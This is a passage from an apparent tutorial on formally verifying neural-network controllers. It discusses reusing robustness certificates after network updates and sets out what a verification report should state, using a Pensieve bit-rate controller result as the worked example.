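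An old certificate can sometimes be extended to a new version of the controller. If no score changes by more than δ anywhere in the perturbation set, the margin falls by at most 2δ. The toy certificate, with a lowest margin of 0.04, would still hold after any update that changes each score by less than 0.02 throughout the set. Proving that the changes are this small requires a query that compares the old and new networks, so for a small controller it is simpler to repeat the original proof on the new network.

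Results for "Pensieve" also refer to several different networks, and a property that holds for one may fail for another. Dethise and colleagues verified weights that Pensieve's developers supplied, while Eliyahu and colleagues trained their own version, as did Zangooei and colleagues.

### Reporting a guarantee

A reader can use a certificate only if the report states what it covers. The table applies this to one of the results of Dethise and colleagues, the attack on the buffer reading in the first Pensieve case:

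| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Controller version | Pensieve with about 110,000 parameters and the developers' weights; the paper does not identify the file |
| Input or range | One made-up input with constant throughput, an average buffer level and a previous bit rate of 1850 kbps; the paper does not list all 25 values |
| Perturbation set and scales | The buffer reading moves by up to ε times its range and the other 24 inputs stay fixed; the paper does not give the range in seconds |
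| Decision rule | Highest score, with ties going to the original choice; Pensieve itself samples |
| Solver and arithmetic | CPLEX with a precision of 10⁻⁸, with the network in exact arithmetic |
| Time | 114 seconds for the whole search; the paper does not state the time limit for this search |
| Result | ε* = 0.335, to a precision of 0.001 |

The version should include a checksum of the weights file, a short code that changes if the file does. The report should also list any approximated activation functions, constraints that link the inputs, and assumptions about how the network responds to the controller's actions.

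When a property covers a range of inputs, the report needs to include the limits on every input and separate counts of certified, refuted and undecided queries. Zangooei and colleagues also publish their trained models, property definitions and solver settings, so others can repeat the checks.

In the Pensieve example, the guarantee is that, with these weights and at this input, an error of up to 33 per cent of the buffer's range does not change which bit rate has the highest score, provided the other 24 inputs are correct. To apply this to a real player, an operator would first have to find out what buffer range Dethise and colleagues used and make the player choose the bit rate with the highest score.
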